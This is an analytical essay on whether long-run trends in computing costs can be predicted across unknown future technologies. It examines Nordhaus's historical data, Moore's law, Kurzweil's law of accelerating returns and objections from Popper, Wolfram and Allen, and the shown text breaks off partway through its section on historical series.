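# Predicting long-run trends in computing when the future technologies are unknown

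## What is being predicted, and what is unknown

Long-run forecasts of computing estimate how much calculation, data storage or communication people will be able to buy decades from now. This is difficult because the underlying technology keeps changing. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and performance figures for 253 devices and sorts the technologies into seven stages: manual reckoning, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. From 1850 to 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Some forecasters extend that decline into the future without knowing what device will come next. Others object that nobody can predict when something not yet invented will arrive.

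Suppose a forecaster in 1950 wants to know what a million calculations will cost shortly after 2000. The fastest machines run on vacuum tubes. The transistor is three years old and will not enter computers until the mid-1950s. Robert Noyce will not conceive the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, until 1959, according to Intel's *Moore's Law*. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, acknowledge that forecasting something new and unanticipated "might seem to be an oxymoron", but argue that cost trends are consistent enough to extend without knowing the engineering behind them.

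A forecast of computing costs can be accurate without anticipating the integrated circuit, but it can fail badly if it extends the wrong stretch of the past. In Nordhaus's figures, the median cost of a million calculations, in 2006 dollars, fell from about $92 for the machines of 1900–1939 to $26 for those of the 1940s, or roughly 5 percent a year. By rough arithmetic, extending that trend to 2003 gives a little over one dollar, more than eight billion times the actual median for 2000–2006 of about $0.00000000014. A forecaster who ignores the data from before the Second World War and uses the rate Nordhaus estimates for the decade after 1945, about 36 percent a year, gets about $0.0000000001, which is very close to the actual median. But in 1950 the forecaster would have had only five years of that decade's data, from a handful of machines.

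### Function and implementation

The 1950 forecast is possible only because it concerns a function, a job that people want done, such as adding numbers or storing a page of text. An implementation is the specific technology that performs the function, such as the relay, the vacuum tube or the silicon transistor. A functional measure describes what a technology delivers and applies to any implementation. The most important one here is price-performance, the computing performance that a unit of inflation-adjusted money buys. According to The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025), the main advantage of calculating the cost of a basic operation is that it works across the complete range of machines.

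Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used measures of this sort for three functions: storing, moving and transforming information. Their series for transforming information runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. They kept only the best performer at each date, which gives an envelope curve, a line that tracks the best available performance regardless of which technology achieves it.

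Someone still has to choose which function to measure, and that choice can become outdated. Nordhaus measured early machines by how fast they added, because they did little else, and recent ones by suites of programs that include chess and quantum chromodynamics. People can also easily mistake an implementation for a function. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines a railway enthusiast in 1890 who extends the growth of American track and expects hundreds of millions of kilometres a century later. The country ended up with fewer than 400,000 kilometres, but Americans travelled more than ever, by road and by air.

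### Four things a forecast may be about

A forecaster in 1950 might be asked to predict any of four things: a functional trend (the cost of calculation in 2000), the technology behind it (the kind of device that will do the calculating), the date of a specific achievement (the year a particular machine or feat will arrive), or the social effects (the consequences for work and wealth). Reasons for confidence in one of these predictions often give little support to another.

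The 1950 forecaster could have been right about the trend and wrong about the device. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, was in nearly the opposite position. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, judged silicon "likely to remain the basic material" but found the rate of progress over the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

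The date of an achievement depends on factors that no performance curve includes. Kelly tells a story, which he has second-hand from the writer Damien Broderick, about the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotting aircraft speed records since the Wright brothers in 1953. Extended, the curve reached orbital speed within about four years, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The story is weaker evidence for the curve than Kelly takes it to be, because the curve tracked speed records rather than launch dates. Broderick himself added that somebody had to want to spend the money, which two governments did.

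Social effects are even less directly tied to the trend. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity growth in many countries weakened from the mid-2000s. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. A forecaster in 2005 could therefore have correctly predicted another decade of cheaper computing but wrongly inferred from it a decade of strong productivity growth.

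### Three degrees of ignorance

"The technology is unknown" can also mean several things. In the mildest case, the candidates are known, but nobody can tell which will succeed. In 1965, for example, Moore described microassembly of individual components, thin-film circuits and semiconductor integrated circuits as competing approaches, and reported that many researchers expected some combination of them. This uncertainty makes a forecast of the functional trend only slightly less reliable, because only one candidate has to succeed for the trend to continue.

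A harder case is one where the candidate technology is known but the engineering is unsolved. Moore forecast circuits with 65,000 components by 1975, when the cheapest circuits per component had about 50. Nobody could yet make such a circuit at a sensible price, but he argued that nothing stood in the way. Existing optical techniques could already pack 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch, a flat circuit has surface available for cooling close to every source of heat, and no physical barrier kept the yield, the share of working circuits in a batch, below 100 percent. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote of the yield. His forecast therefore rested on both an extrapolated trend and an argument from physics. The Air Force curve belongs here too, because large rockets had been flying since the German V-2 of the 1940s, although Kelly says that no technology for the journey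 existed.

The hardest case is a technology that nobody has conceived, which for practical purposes was true of the integrated circuit in 1950. Forecasters cannot argue that such a technology is feasible, so they have only the record of earlier replacements. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes one in Edge's *The Singularity*. Manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then the transistor, which works on a different principle, replaced them. Kurzweil's own forecast is less bold than this history might suggest, because he already has a candidate to follow the shrinking transistor, massively parallel computing in three dimensions.

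The further ahead forecasters look, the less they know about which technologies will matter. In 1950, a forecaster predicting computing in 1955 had to weigh tubes against transistors, and one predicting 1960 had to guess how soon engineers would make transistors cheap and reliable. A forecaster predicting 2000 had no known candidate technologies to compare.

### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period, and exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor. Starting from 1, a quantity that gains 1 every two years stands at 6 after a decade, while one that doubles every two years stands at 32. The doubling time T sums up exponential growth in one number:

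y(t) = y(0) × 2^(t/T)

Economists often quote logarithmic growth rates. Dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by such a rate gives the doubling time, or the halving time for a falling cost. The cost of calculation fell 36 percent a year after 1945, which is 45 percent in Nordhaus's logarithmic terms, so it halved about every year and a half.

A logarithmic chart makes the shapes easy to tell apart. Each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and linear growth as a curve that flattens. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upward because its doubling time shrinks. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims a "double" exponential for computing, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues fitted that curve and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite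 date and so must stop describing real growth before then. All six of their series grew faster than a plain exponential. They could not tell from the data which of the faster curves was right, although the curves diverge widely within a few decades.

An S-curve starts slowly, rises fast and levels off at a ceiling. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of its initial value, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent. Early data from an S-curve are therefore almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, and a forecaster who has nothing else can say very little about where the ceiling is.

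### Moore's law, narrow and generalized

In its narrow form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore originally tracked the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, but it also makes more of the circuits defective, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Computer History Museum's *1965* records that he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, with the number doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The narrow law describes only one implementation, the integrated circuit, so it has no meaning for vacuum tubes and nobody could have stated it in 1950.

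The generalized form says that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Farmer and Lafond write it as

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p is the unit cost and μ the rate of change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Each technology has its own μ, which one can learn only from data. Solar modules have fallen in price by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity in the United States grew two or three times dearer. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from a research institute concerned with advanced AI, calls exponential trends surprisingly common, but they are far from universal: Kelly points out that the hardness of steel and the fuel economy of cars follow no such path. He also puts solar panels on the list of failures, which looks like a mistake. A steady 10 percent a year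 is exponential, only slow beside a chip. Neither form of Moore's law covers the passage from one implementation to the next. That is the business of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that progress feeds on itself and so carries over.

People often use "Moore's law" for any improvement in computers, which causes errors. The familiar 18-month doubling refers to chip performance and comes from David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned that chips would have faster transistors as well as more of them. Even Nordhaus credits this doubling to Moore. Transistor count, clock speed (the number of internal ticks per second), energy efficiency (calculations per kilowatt-hour) and price-performance grow at different rates, as Nordhaus's medians for successive decades show for several of them.

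| Between the medians for | Computing power | Cost of computation | Clock speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | +24.9 | −31.1 | +13.2 | +10.7 |
| 1970s and 1980s | +7.9 | −28.8 | +4.2 | −7.9 |
| 1980s and 1990s | +53.7 | −74.2 | +30.0 | +53.0 |
| 1990s and 2000–2006 | +36.7 | −60.6 | +27.7 | +41.8 |

*Average logarithmic change, percent per year, from Nordhaus.*

Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine hardly got faster and its memory shrank, presumably because small personal computers had joined the sample. But the cost of computation fell more than twelvefold. An analyst who followed clock speed would have reported almost no progress. Transistor counts also understate growth in computing power. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

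### What a small error in the rate does over 30 years

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^15, or 32,768, in 30 years. If the true doubling time is 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of only 2^12, or 4,096, and the forecast is eight times too high. The two growth rates, about 41 and 32 percent a year, might be hard to tell apart in a short, noisy series. The forecast error doubles every 10 years, so it is twofold after 10 years and fourfold after 20.

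The same error looks smaller when expressed as a date. At the slower rate, the quantity reaches 32,768 after 37.5 years instead of the predicted 30.

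## Theoretical arguments for and against predictability

That arithmetic assumes that a growth rate persists after the technology behind it has stopped improving. People have argued for decades about whether this assumption is justified, often with little data. Kurzweil makes the fullest case for it in a 2001 essay and in later talks and replies. His opponents include Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, who were thinking mainly about brains. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre had earlier raised more general objections, with history and social science in mind.

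Kurzweil's case for predictability has three distinct parts. First, he argues that many unpredictable projects add up to a predictable total, which would explain why a trend is smooth. Second, he argues that each generation of tools helps to build the next, which would explain why the trend is exponential. Third, he argues that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. Only this third argument would explain how the trend could continue beyond the limits of any one technology.

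### Is technology like a gas?

In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) offered to predict the cost of a MIPS of computing (a million instructions per second) in 2010, or of sequencing one base pair of DNA in 2012, and expected to be right. He made no such offer for any particular project. He explained the difference by analogy with thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the temperature and pressure of trillions of molecules follow simple laws.

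A gas is predictable because its molecules average out, and how well things average out depends on how independent they are. Suppose that n projects each contribute an improvement with variance s², and that any two contributions have correlation r. Then

variance of the average = s² × (1/n + r(n − 1)/n)

For 100 independent projects (r = 0), the standard deviation of the average is 0.10s, a tenth of the figure for a single project. If r = 0.2, it is 0.46s, about the same as for five independent projects. Adding more projects barely reduces it, because at that correlation it cannot fall below about 0.45s. By contrast, a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules that move almost independently, so their average energy fluctuates by roughly one part in 10^11.

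The value 0.2 is an illustration, but the correlation among leading chip projects is very unlikely to be near zero. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make almost all of the most advanced processors. All three buy the machines that print the finest patterns from one supplier, ASML, so a delay there can delay them all. Research on possible successors to silicon may be more independent, since optical and quantum computers can fail for different physical reasons, though the same governments and investors fund much of the work.

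Kurzweil (2007) offers some evidence against the worry about shared shocks. He charted the average price of a transistor and remarked on how smooth the trend was, although it reflected the work of thousands of companies through "wars and recessions". If events of that size left no visible mark, their effects were presumably small compared with the trend. But the chart's logarithmic axis makes large deviations look small. By his figures, a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, so the price fell through seven powers of ten. Chip buyers would notice a year in which transistors cost twice what the trend implied, but on the chart it would be a bump of about 4 percent of the height, which a viewer could easily miss.

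Having many projects also reduces uncertainty much less for an envelope curve, which tracks the best result at any time, than for an average. If the results of 100 independent projects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best result has a standard deviation of about 0.43s, compared with 0.10s for the average.

The analogy between technical progress and a gas is weakest for long-run forecasts. Gas in a sealed, insulated container stays much the same from day to day because conservation of energy fixes the average energy of its molecules, whereas no conservation law fixes the average rate of technical progress. Having many projects may keep the outcome close to the mean, but a forecaster still has to predict what the mean will be in 2050. And if the industry never makes up a lost year, errors accumulate from year to year instead of cancelling.

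### Tools that build better tools

The feedback argument gives a reason for the mean to keep rising. Kurzweil holds that more capable tools help people design the next tools, and that success attracts more money, which speeds up the work again. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used workstations that worked out many details of the next design.

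The model in Kurzweil's essay has two main variables. V is price-performance, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give

dW/dt = cW, so W(t) = W(0) × e^(ct)

where c combines the two constants of proportionality. Knowledge grows exponentially, and so does price-performance, with a doubling time of 0.693/c.

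Kurzweil believed that his data showed something faster. By his reckoning, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. So he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V, which gives

dW/dt = cN(0)e^(gt)W, so W(t) = W(0) × exp[(cN(0)/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

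This is a double exponential, because the growth rate of W is cN and rises as fast as spending does. The solution that Kurzweil prints is different. It has the square of t in the exponent, so the growth rate would rise only in a straight line. The slip does not affect his projections, because he takes those from a separate formula that he matched to twentieth-century machines, and that one is a true double exponential:

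calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula is about four years in 1900, a little over 14 months in 2000 and just over four months in 2100. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil also changes the unit from conventional calculations to neural network calculations, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper. He equates this difference to about six years of progress.

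The model fits Kurzweil's own figures badly. In the 2007 talk, he said that spending on information technology had grown by 18 percent a year, after inflation, for 45 years. That is about a 1,700-fold increase, and in the model the growth rate of knowledge should have risen by the same factor. Yet when the doubling time falls from two years to one, the growth rate only doubles, so something offset nearly all of the effect of the extra spending.

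Diminishing returns would do it. Suppose that existing knowledge helps less than proportionally, so that

dW/dt = cN × W^φ

Kurzweil's model is the case φ = 1. If φ is above 1, W reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the hyperbola that Nagy and colleagues fitted. If φ is below 1 and spending is constant, the solution is

W(t) = [W(0)^(1−φ) + (1−φ)cNt]^(1/(1−φ))

which is only polynomial growth. With φ = 0.5, for example, knowledge eventually grows as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. An exponential trend is still possible, but only if spending also rises exponentially, and the growth rate of W then settles at g/(1−φ).

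Spending that grows 18 percent a year and price-performance that doubles every year are consistent with a φ of about 0.76. If spending then stopped growing, price-performance would improve about 60-fold in the next decade instead of 1,000-fold, and about 1,800-fold in 30 years instead of a billionfold. Until spending changes, a forecaster who looks only at the price curve sees the same straight line on a logarithmic chart in both cases. Any serious test of the feedback argument should therefore include the growth of research effort.

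The writer Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, makes a similar point about AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to assume that every design starts from nothing, whereas real designers usually start from the previous machine. But his calculation shows how feedback can exist and still be too weak to sustain acceleration.

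Kurzweil considered his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design each raise performance by their own factor. This is a good point, but multiplying effects would produce exponential growth even without feedback. Ten innovations a year that each raise performance by 5 percent would multiply it by about 1.6 every year. The growth lasts only as long as people keep finding ten such innovations a year, so it depends on how quickly they become harder to find.

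Kurzweil's equations leave out the knowledge that could be lost in a switch to an unknown technology, and more spending does not fill that gap. They treat knowledge of how to build computers as a single stock, W, but some of it applies to only one implementation. Skill in sealing vacuum tubes was of little use for purifying silicon, while programming and the logical design of processors carried over. In the simple version of the model, a change of implementation that made half of W useless would set progress back by one doubling time, and losing 90 percent would set it back by a little over three. Such delays would be tolerable if they happened once or twice a century.

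### Succession when a technology stalls

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001), a reply to Jaron Lanier, describes the history of computing as a cascade of such curves. He argues that as the limits of one technology become apparent, the pressure to find another increases, and the shift to the next S-curve keeps overall growth exponential.

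Pressure to find a successor does rise when the standard product stops improving, because a rival that was never worth developing can become a good investment. But demand for a successor does not guarantee that one exists. For the overall trend to be exponential, the ceilings of successive technologies also have to rise by about the same factor at about equal intervals. If each new technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last and arrives 20 years later, the overall trend doubles about every two years. If the interval is 30 years, the doubling time is about three years. The argument from rising pressure does not determine how high the ceilings are or how long the intervals last.

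Lanier had objected that dinosaurs did not keep growing indefinitely. Kurzweil answered that a bigger body is not always an advantage, whereas better price-performance always is. He also argued that transport had stopped improving so fast because cheaper communication had met many of the needs once met by travel, leaving little pressure for a new kind of vehicle. That may be right about business trips, but it is too convenient as a general defence, because one can say of almost any stalled trend that demand has moved elsewhere. The claim is testable only if the forecaster states beforehand which function the forecast covers, and Kurzweil does at least confine his strongest claims to the processing and movement of information.

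In his essay, he counts at least four successful replacements in computing. For someone who knew nothing else and initially treated every success rate as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a five-in-six chance that a fifth would succeed and a five-in-seven chance that the next two both would. These odds are good but far from certain. They are probably also too high, because people study computing partly because its trend continued, and they would have paid less attention to a technology that stalled for good after its second replacement.

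### Moore's law as a plan

Kurzweil's essay also quotes a rival explanation for the regularity of chip progress from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kelly, on The Technium, quotes Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, as similarly saying that it "is really about people's belief system". Moore also wrote in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

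A new generation of chips needs finer masks, new light-sensitive coatings and better machines, which come from different companies. A company that finishes its part two years early gains little if the others are not ready. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began to publish roadmaps that set out what the industry had to achieve and when. Raj Gupta, who ran the chemicals firm Rohm and Haas, said the roadmap specified the performance of new materials "and by which date". Chipmakers also feared falling behind if they did not keep up with the predicted pace. The forecast therefore became a shared deadline that thousands of engineers worked to meet.

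Companies could change the rate of progress as well as follow it. Moore recalled that once the industry noticed that a new generation of process technology arrived every three years, firms began moving to two years to get ahead of their competitors. Kelly describes something similar with hard disks. From 1956 IBM, which owned the patents, held growth in storage density to about 25 percent a year, doubling it roughly every three years, and kept its profits comfortable. Competitors with smaller disks then began to improve faster. In 1990 IBM raised its target to 60 percent a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 percent. Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate guessed that doubling the rate of progress would take somewhat less than double the research money.

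Kelly thinks belief cannot be the whole explanation, because several trends began before anyone noticed them. Disk density was improving exponentially almost a decade before Moore's paper. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published exponential curves for DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for such a fall in costs. Kurzweil's chart of calculating machines starts around 1900, long before any roadmap. Belief is also clearly not sufficient, because battery makers have not kept pace with chip makers.

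Chips had a physical advantage that batteries lacked. In the 1960s Mead calculated that shrinking a transistor improved its efficiency by the cube of the reduction in size. Speed, power consumption and cost all improved together, so engineers faced few trade-offs. Most plausibly, expectations steadied and sped up a trend that physics already allowed.

A roadmap can coordinate only people who know what they are trying to build, so roadmaps give little reason to expect a trend to continue across an unknown change of technology. In 1940, for example, nobody could have sent suppliers a schedule for photoresist, a material later used to make chips. Expectations can still help sustain a trend by persuading governments and firms to fund a search among several candidate technologies. They can also hurt progress if investors decide that the trend is over and withdraw.

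The roadmaps also weaken some of the evidence for extrapolation. The accuracy of Moore's law in the years when an industry was working to meet it is weak evidence for the reliability of trends that nobody is trying to fulfil. Coordination may also explain part of the smoothness that Kurzweil attributes to the averaging of independent efforts. In the gas formula, the projects would then be highly correlated, and the curve would be smooth because they shared a timetable.

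### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

Popper raised a more basic objection. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows patterns or laws that social scientists can discover and use to foretell its course. By 1957, when *The Poverty of Historicism* appeared as a book, he had come to think that his earlier criticisms showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he offered a refutation on what he called "strictly logical reasons". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument, which runs in outline as follows:

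1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the historicists are aiming at something impossible.

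The key step in Popper's argument, as Mises Wire observes, is the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He defended it by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. If a physicist worked out today the theory that she would otherwise discover in 2040, it would no longer be a discovery of 2040. A machine that tried to calculate its own future output would have to include that calculation, and Popper held that it would finish only after the event. He extended the conclusion to societies whose members predict and influence one another.

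MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just done it. He had to describe the invention to predict it, and describing it amounted to inventing it. Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, traces MacIntyre's criticism of the human sciences to a radical, anti-elitist humanism that he took from the first British New Left. MacIntyre was criticising experts who claimed authority over other people and was not concerned with cost curves.

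A forecaster can predict a quantity without describing the inventions that will affect it, as the 1950 example showed. An insurer estimates how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. MacIntyre had no objection to this kind of forecast, and he counted statistical regularities, such as the larger number of colds in winter, among the predictable parts of social life. His story also covers only inventions that one cannot describe without making them. It does not cover Moore's circuit of 65,000 components, which was easy to describe long before anybody could make it.

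That reply answers MacIntyre but only part of Popper's argument. The future price of computing depends on what people will discover, so if the discoveries are unpredictable, the price would seem to be unpredictable too. To forecast it anyway, the forecaster has to assume that many different discoveries would lead to about the same price. This is plausible when there are a dozen possible routes to cheaper computing. But if only one undiscovered device could keep costs falling, forecasting the cost amounts to forecasting that device, and Popper's objection applies in full. Whether the routes are many or few is a question of physics and engineering, not logic.

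Popper accepted that economists and others could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions, and he saw such predictions as the way to test their theories. A forecaster can restate an extrapolation as a conditional prediction that the cost of computing will keep halving at regular intervals if research spending keeps rising at its past rate and at least one workable technology has a higher ceiling than silicon. Restating the forecast this way makes the assumptions explicit and the forecast easier to check, but less useful to somebody who wants to know the cost in 2050, because that person must now predict the spending and the ceiling.

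Popper made a separate objection in the same book, which may be more damaging to Kurzweil than the logical one. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he says that nobody can test a universal law by observing "one unique process", however carefully. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar cannot foresee the butterfly, though an entomologist who has watched a thousand easily can. The history of computing is also a single process, and its four or five changes of technology are stages in it. Meeting this objection therefore requires examining many technologies to find out how often their trends continued, as Farmer and Lafond set out to do.

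### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle. He argues that for some systems, even someone who knows all the rules can learn what the system will do only by following every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. If the world's research effort is such a system, no theory of innovation could predict which device will follow silicon.

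Computational irreducibility does not rule out a forecast of price-performance. Wolfram holds that irreducible systems contain pockets in which simple descriptions work. For example, no shortcut gives the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas's pressure obeys a simple equation. Irreducibility gives no way to tell in advance whether the cost of computing lies in such a pocket, so the only guide is how well simple formulas have predicted that cost in the past.

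### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Allen and Greaves published an article in *Technology Review* against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, a time when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. They wrote that Kurzweil's law was not a physical law, and that attempts like it to forecast the future from the past "work until they don't". They also argued that more computing power would not be enough, because people would need much better software and would have to understand human cognition before they could write it. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from both sides.

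Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come slowly. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. They called this the complexity brake. They thought it was especially severe for the brain, because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. They also denied that science advances on a schedule, writing that important breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*).

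In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen and Greaves that most scientific laws, including the laws of thermodynamics, describe the combined effect of many smaller events. This is true, but physicists can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the mechanics of molecules and have tested them on many gases, while nobody has done either for the law of accelerating returns.

He also accused Allen of confusing a paradigm, his word for a particular technological approach, with the longer trajectory, and again used the shift from vacuum tubes to transistors as his example. The distinction is sound, and any forecast of a functional measure depends on it. But Allen's remark still applies to the longer trajectory, because a sequence of technologies can also end.

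Kurzweil argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit into the genome. In his earlier reply to Lanier, he estimated the genome's useful information at 23 million bytes after removing repetition, which is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain must therefore contain much repeated structure. This argument sets a reasonable limit on the length of the instructions, but it is a weak guide to how hard they are to understand. Wolfram's irreducible systems can have very short rules and still allow no shortcut for predicting their behavior.

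Kurzweil accepted that software improves more slowly than hardware. He had told Lanier that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors. Over 30 years, the first rate gives a 32-fold improvement and the second about a billionfold. Both are exponential, but anyone who needs both software and hardware would have to plan around the slower rate.

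AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's article into numbered claims and finds that it gives too little support to judge the important ones. It is hard to tell whether slow progress will miss a given date without comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI are advancing and how far they have to go. One of the article's premises also looks weaker now, because developers have built language models that hold conversations and write software without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

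That mistake doesn't refute the brake, which applies to any field that gets harder as it advances. In the feedback model, the brake corresponds to a low or falling φ. Gros argues similarly in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* that established sciences see diminishing returns to funding. One of his cases is human life expectancy, which has risen linearly for 170 years. That is much slower than exponential growth, but extending the line would have predicted life expectancy rather well. Both Allen and Kurzweil tended to overlook that a brake can change the shape of a trend without making it less predictable.

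### What would have to be true

Much of this dispute could be tested against evidence if each side said what it expected to see. *New report*, which announces a paper on how machine intelligence might improve itself, similarly proposes that each side formally state its assumed return on investment and say which alternatives history has already falsified. It is fair to ask the same of people who disagree about computing costs.

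| Argument | Condition it needs | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many projects average out | Projects succeed or fail for mostly separate reasons, around a stable mean rate | Whether delays at rival firms coincide, and whether forecast errors cancel or accumulate |
| Tools build better tools | Returns to knowledge do not fall as knowledge grows | The rate of progress in a period when research spending was flat |
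| A new technology takes over | A successor with a higher ceiling is ready in time | How long progress slowed around past replacements, including cases where none came |
| Shared expectations keep the trend on course | Companies know what to build and when | Whether trends were as steady before anybody published a target |
| Unknown discoveries defeat forecasts (Popper) | The quantity depends on a few particular discoveries | Whether cost forecasts that crossed a change of technology did worse than others of equal length |
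| No shortcut exists (Wolfram) | Total costs are as irreducible as individual projects | Whether a simple formula beats a "no change" forecast on data it has not seen |
| Complexity brake | Problems get harder faster than tools improve | The research effort behind each successive doubling |

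## Historical series that span several computing technologies

Several of these tests need a record of computing performance that spans more than one technology. Researchers have to assemble such a record from machines that did different jobs, and their choices of measure, machines and starting date affect the growth rates they find.

### How to join a calculator to a microprocessor

Nordhaus measured devices by their function, the number of standard computations they perform per second, and set calculation by hand equal to one. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power.

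He then needed a way to compare machines with different abilities. The roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed one in his book *Mind Children*:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator estimates how much information a machine handles in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming additions are seven times as common as multiplications. Doubling the memory adds only 1 to the numerator, while halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the result, so the formula mostly measures speed. Many early machines could not multiply, and for these Nordhaus assumed that the operator multiplied by repeated addition.

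Nordhaus estimated each machine's annual capital cost as 10 percent of its price for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. He divided the hourly cost by the machine's speed to get the cost of a computation, which he corrected for inflation. A server that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so assuming 2,000 overstates its capital cost per hour more than fourfold. That error is small compared with a seven-trillion-fold gain, but it could distort the estimate for a decade in which people began to use their machines more intensively.

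The last step is to join the measurements from different eras into one series. Nordhaus used addition times for the oldest machines and benchmarks, which are suites of test programs, for recent ones. For the period in between, he used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated to the performance of real computers. Analysts can link two scales using a machine that has a score on both. If it scores 10 on the old scale and 40 on the new one, they divide all the new scores by four and continue the old series. Coyle and Hampton used reference machines in this way to link three versions of SPEC, an industry benchmark.

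Each join can introduce an error, and the errors multiply. Nordhaus therefore compared the two ends of his series directly. The economist Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer, which took 60 and 315 seconds respectively. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, while the joined series gave 410 billion. The two estimates are close, but the comparison checks only arithmetic, and modern computers do many other things.

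The data for early machines are much weaker. Nordhaus and an assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered only 12 reasonably reliable on both performance and price. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. Measured speed also depended heavily on the operator. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus finished the addition problems in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. This result implies that the abacus was about four and a half times as fast as calculation by hand, but Japanese licensing examinations implied an advantage of only about 10 percent at the lowest grade.

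### Four series

Kurzweil's 2001 essay charts 49 machines from 1900 to 1998, spanning electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Only five date from before 1939, so the early part of the curve depends on very few points. The first point is largely hypothetical because it represents Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which, as Nordhaus notes, nobody built in Babbage's lifetime.

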